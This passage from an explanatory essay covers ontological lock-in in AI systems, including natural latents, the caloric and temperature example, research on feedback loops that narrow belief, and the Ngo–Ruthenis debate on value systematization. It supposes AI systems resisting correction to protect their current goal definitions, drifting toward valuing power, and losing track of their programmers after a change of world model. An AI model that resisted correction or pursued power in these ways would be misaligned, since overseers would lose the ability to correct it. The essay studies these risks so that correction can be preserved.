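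A machine can cause ontological lock-in by preserving the original concepts in its goal. Its designers might build it to do this to prevent drift. The machine might also resist correction, because it will usually achieve less of its goal as currently defined if someone changes the definition. *The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis* (2025) predicts that models will become harder to steer as they become more capable and more aware of their situation, with a fairly sudden onset. One proposed test is to retrain a model until it abandons a settled refusal, and measure how much the retraining damages its other abilities. After the onset, the damage should grow faster as the retraining goes further. These predictions have not yet been confirmed. GPT-4o, at least, was far from fixed, since training on 6,000 examples of insecure code was enough to change its character.

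### Thinking in the machine's categories

A society can also become tied to a set of concepts if people come to think in the categories their AI systems supply, even if no machine resists correction. In *Ontologies in Design*, Haghighi, Landay and colleagues (2025) use "ontological harm" to mean the long-term damage done when a system limits what people can imagine or talk about. When they asked GPT-4o for a picture of a tree, it drew symmetrical branches on an isolated trunk with no visible roots. Mentioning that the user came from Iran gave the picture a supposedly Iranian style but left the basic idea of a tree unchanged. Someone who studies how trees exchange nutrients with fungi might picture the roots first.

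Haghighi and colleagues also put 14 questions to four chatbots, including GPT-4. Some of the chatbots defined "human" in several ways, such as biologically and philosophically, but they always started from the idea of a human as a separate biological individual. The chatbots considered alternatives, such as people as interconnected beings, only when the questions explicitly asked for them.

More varied training data might not fix this, because the chatbots could describe other views on request and so must have learned something about them. Later stages of development can narrow the range of views a model expresses. In training on human feedback, raters usually choose between a few answers the model wrote, so they can't reward a perspective that none of them takes. Developers then build further assumptions into software that others copy. One well-known system of simulated characters ranks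 memories partly by importance, scoring a breakup high and breakfast low, but leaves out dreams, which are important in many cultures.

Haghighi and colleagues asked each chatbot each question only once, and the chatbots are now several generations old. Their examples show what the chatbots produce by default, but they can't show whether that output has narrowed anyone's thinking.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model how such narrowing could happen. One AI system and N − 1 people are all trying to estimate the same quantity, and each keeps receiving new, noisy evidence. The AI system learns from the people, giving each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person learns from the AI system with a weight of λ₂. People treat its view as independent evidence even though it is partly made up of their own views, so they count the same evidence twice. If

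(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1,

the group becomes more and more confident in a false answer. For example, with 100 people and both weights at 0.11, one unit of confidence passes through the AI system and comes back as 1.21 units spread across the group. After ten trips, it has grown to 6.7 units, and early errors drown out new evidence. With both weights at 0.09, it shrinks to 0.12 units, and the group eventually finds the truth. The threshold is easier to reach in a larger group, although people may also give each voice less weight as the group grows.

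Qiu and colleagues then used a small language model to simulate 100 people who repeatedly consulted an "authority" about topics such as population decline. The authority's views came entirely from the group. On all four topics, opinions ended up clustered near one extreme. The same model was used for everyone, though, so its own biases may have contributed.

The evidence from real conversations is mixed. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics and religion in people's messages across about 840,000 conversations with OpenAI's models. Variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend bent downward at all three dates when a new version of a model replaced an old one. When they controlled for who the users were, all six measures still pointed to a loss of variety after new versions, but only two of the results were statistically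 significant.

Their main concern is false belief, which is easier to correct than a bad concept. In the model, everyone already agrees about which quantity to estimate. Chemists who argued about how much caloric a piece of iron contained could correct each other's figures for years without asking whether caloric existed.

### Why temperature outlived caloric

The theorem about Alice and Bob implies that any concepts that are natural latents should survive a change of theory wherever the old theory's predictions were right. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use this result to check their concepts before anyone has thought of the new theory.

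Temperature is the clearest success, and it is very nearly a natural latent over separate regions of a gas. Scientists have explained it with caloric, then moving molecules, then quantum mechanics, but a bath that was at 40°C under the first theory is still at 40°C under the last. De Blanc's machine could therefore get through its crisis if its goal referred to the quantity that has the same value in different parts of the room, instead of to the movement of atoms.

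Caloric is a more complicated case. Chemists assumed that this heat fluid could not be created or destroyed, which works well for mixing water. If you pour a kilogram of water at 80°C into a kilogram at 20°C in an insulated vessel, you get two kilograms at 50°C, and the hot water loses as much heat as the cold water gains. But in 1798 Benjamin Thompson, Count Rumford, reported that boring a cannon with a blunt drill produced heat for as long as the drill turned, whereas a fixed stock of fluid in the metal would have run out.

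The theorem accounts for both results. For the water, the two observables are the state of the vessel just after mixing and its state an hour later. You can work out the total heat from either one, and once you know it, knowing the early swirls barely helps you predict the later ones. Wentworth and Lorell expect conserved quantities to be natural latents in cases like this. The total heat should therefore appear in any later theory that meets the theorem's conditions, and it does, as thermal energy. For the cannon, the caloric theory made a wrong prediction, so the theorem's guarantee never applied. Scientists gave up the fluid and the belief that heat is always conserved, but they kept the calculations for mixing water.

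The guarantee therefore covers a concept, even one like temperature, only in a particular range of situations. A lit fluorescent tube has no single temperature, because its electrons are at about 11,000 K while the gas around them is not far above room temperature. A machine told to keep the tube at 300 K would have to choose which of the two temperatures to control.

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes a default for such cases: if something you value turns out to consist of something else, you should value that in the same way. This is easy when heat turns out to be moving particles. It is harder when one word covers two different things, such as the heat of a fireplace and the heat of a chili pepper, because you might want to keep both or decide that you only ever cared about one.

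### Which of these do moral concepts resemble?

A machine could keep its moral concepts as its world model improved if they are like temperature, but if they are like caloric, it would have to replace some of them, perhaps with something people wouldn't have chosen. A debate between the AI researcher Richard Ngo and Thane Ruthenis bears on which is more likely.

In *Value systematization*, Ngo describes how an agent can come to see its existing values as special cases of simpler and broader ones, as physicists came to see Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Utilitarians, for example, start with much the same moral intuitions as other people but end up caring mainly about maximizing welfare. A preference for simplicity makes this change more likely, while a preference for keeping existing values, which Ngo calls conservatism, makes it less likely.

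Ngo worries that AI systems will simplify their values in harmful ways. For example, a system that valued curiosity, better tools and a stock of resources might come to value power over the world instead. But he doubts that a system would end up wanting to fill the universe with some meaningless molecular shape. How simple a value is depends on the concepts an agent already has, and even a superintelligence will have concepts at many scales. "Human flourishing" may not be much more complicated than "power" when expressed in those concepts.

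Ruthenis asked why a wish for simpler values would be strong enough to override the values themselves, and proposed a different explanation. If someone who cares about two friends, Alice and Bob, starts planning on the scale of nations, they may decide to improve the whole economy for their friends' sake. An ideal agent would remember that the economy was only a means of helping them, but people tend to forget this and come to care about humanity in general. On this account, learning about higher levels of the world gives an agent new ways to pursue its goals but no reason to change them.

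Ngo replied that a new high-level concept often changes the lower-level ones. Before Darwin, people had an idea that living things were well fitted to their surroundings, mixed up with their religious beliefs. Darwin's theory showed that this idea of fitness was too vague to keep as it was. Moral rules have similar gaps. "Don't lie" doesn't settle what counts as a lie, and two rules can conflict with no way to decide which takes priority. Another commenter suggested that people could fill these gaps with exceptions instead of a simpler principle, as chess players do when they learn which combinations of pieces work well together.

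Ruthenis then offered a simpler case, in which you want a particular gear to turn once a minute. If your model of the gear is accurate, learning what the rest of the machine does gives you no reason to want anything different. Ngo answered that relativity would complicate your idea of a minute, and wear your idea of the same gear. If the gear repaired itself until none of its original atoms remained, you might find it simpler to care about whichever gear moves the piston. Ruthenis considered these ontological crises, or cases of discovering what you had valued all along, and thought Ngo was conflating different processes.

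Their views were closer by the end. Ngo agreed that a value wouldn't change if the agent's model was right at the level where the value was defined and no other value conflicted with it. He added that every real agent's concepts are incomplete, and that most human values concern things far more complicated than gears.

Ruthenis's condition resembles the theorem's requirement that the old theory make correct predictions about the relevant parts of the world. Some moral concepts may meet it. Pain is a good candidate, because you can often recognize it from an animal's behavior or physiology, and neuroscience has so far explained pain without discarding the concept. Moral desert looks less secure. Many people think a wrongdoer deserves punishment only if they freely chose the act, and Arbital points out that nobody seems able to define that kind of freedom coherently. Most moral concepts are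 probably more like fitness, which biologists kept but changed.

A machine may keep a concept but stop valuing what it refers to. In an Arbital example, people who value warmth for its own sake learn that heat is only moving particles. They could consistently go on valuing warmth or lose interest in it, and they would still use the concept of temperature in physics either way. Similarly, the theorem could show that a more advanced machine would still be able to represent pain, but not that it would still have the goal of preventing it.

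### A test for which concepts to fix

Belief in natural abstractions could encourage lock-in. A designer who thinks "person" or "harm" is part of the structure of the world has less reason to leave its definition open. In 1820 a physicist could have made a good case for fixing the concept of caloric. It was simple, it predicted what happens when you mix hot and cold water, and Laplace had used it to correct Newton's figure for the speed of sound.

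Wide agreement also isn't a reliable sign that a concept is safe to fix. If people and AI systems all use the same concept, the structure of the world may have led them to it independently, or they may have learned it from each other through a loop like the one Qiu and colleagues describe.

A defender of the hypothesis can reply that the conditions for a natural latent are a better test than agreement. We would measure the concept's mediation and redundancy errors, and fix the concept only if both were small. Testing caloric on cannons as well as vessels of water would have revealed large errors.

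But the test depends on someone thinking of the cannon. A concept can pass on all the evidence anyone has collected and still fail in a situation that only a powerful machine would create. The test will also reject some concepts that people have good reason to keep, such as sincerity, which often fails the redundancy condition. Nobody has yet measured either kind of error for a moral concept.

A cautious designer could fix a concept only for the range of situations in which it has passed testing, and have the machine consult people in all other situations. But Arbital points out that the machine needs a concept of a programmer to consult its programmers, and that concept can also fail when the machine's model of the world changes. If the machine's definition required programmers to be made of indivisible atoms, the machine would find no programmers once it learned that the universe is made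 of quantum fields.

A few concepts, such as who may correct the machine and what counts as a correction, have to stay stable for its other concepts to remain open to change. Researchers could begin testing whether these concepts stay stable by using a simulated world. They would train an agent to accept corrections from one character, let it discover that the world's apparent atoms have parts, and see whether it still accepted that character's corrections.
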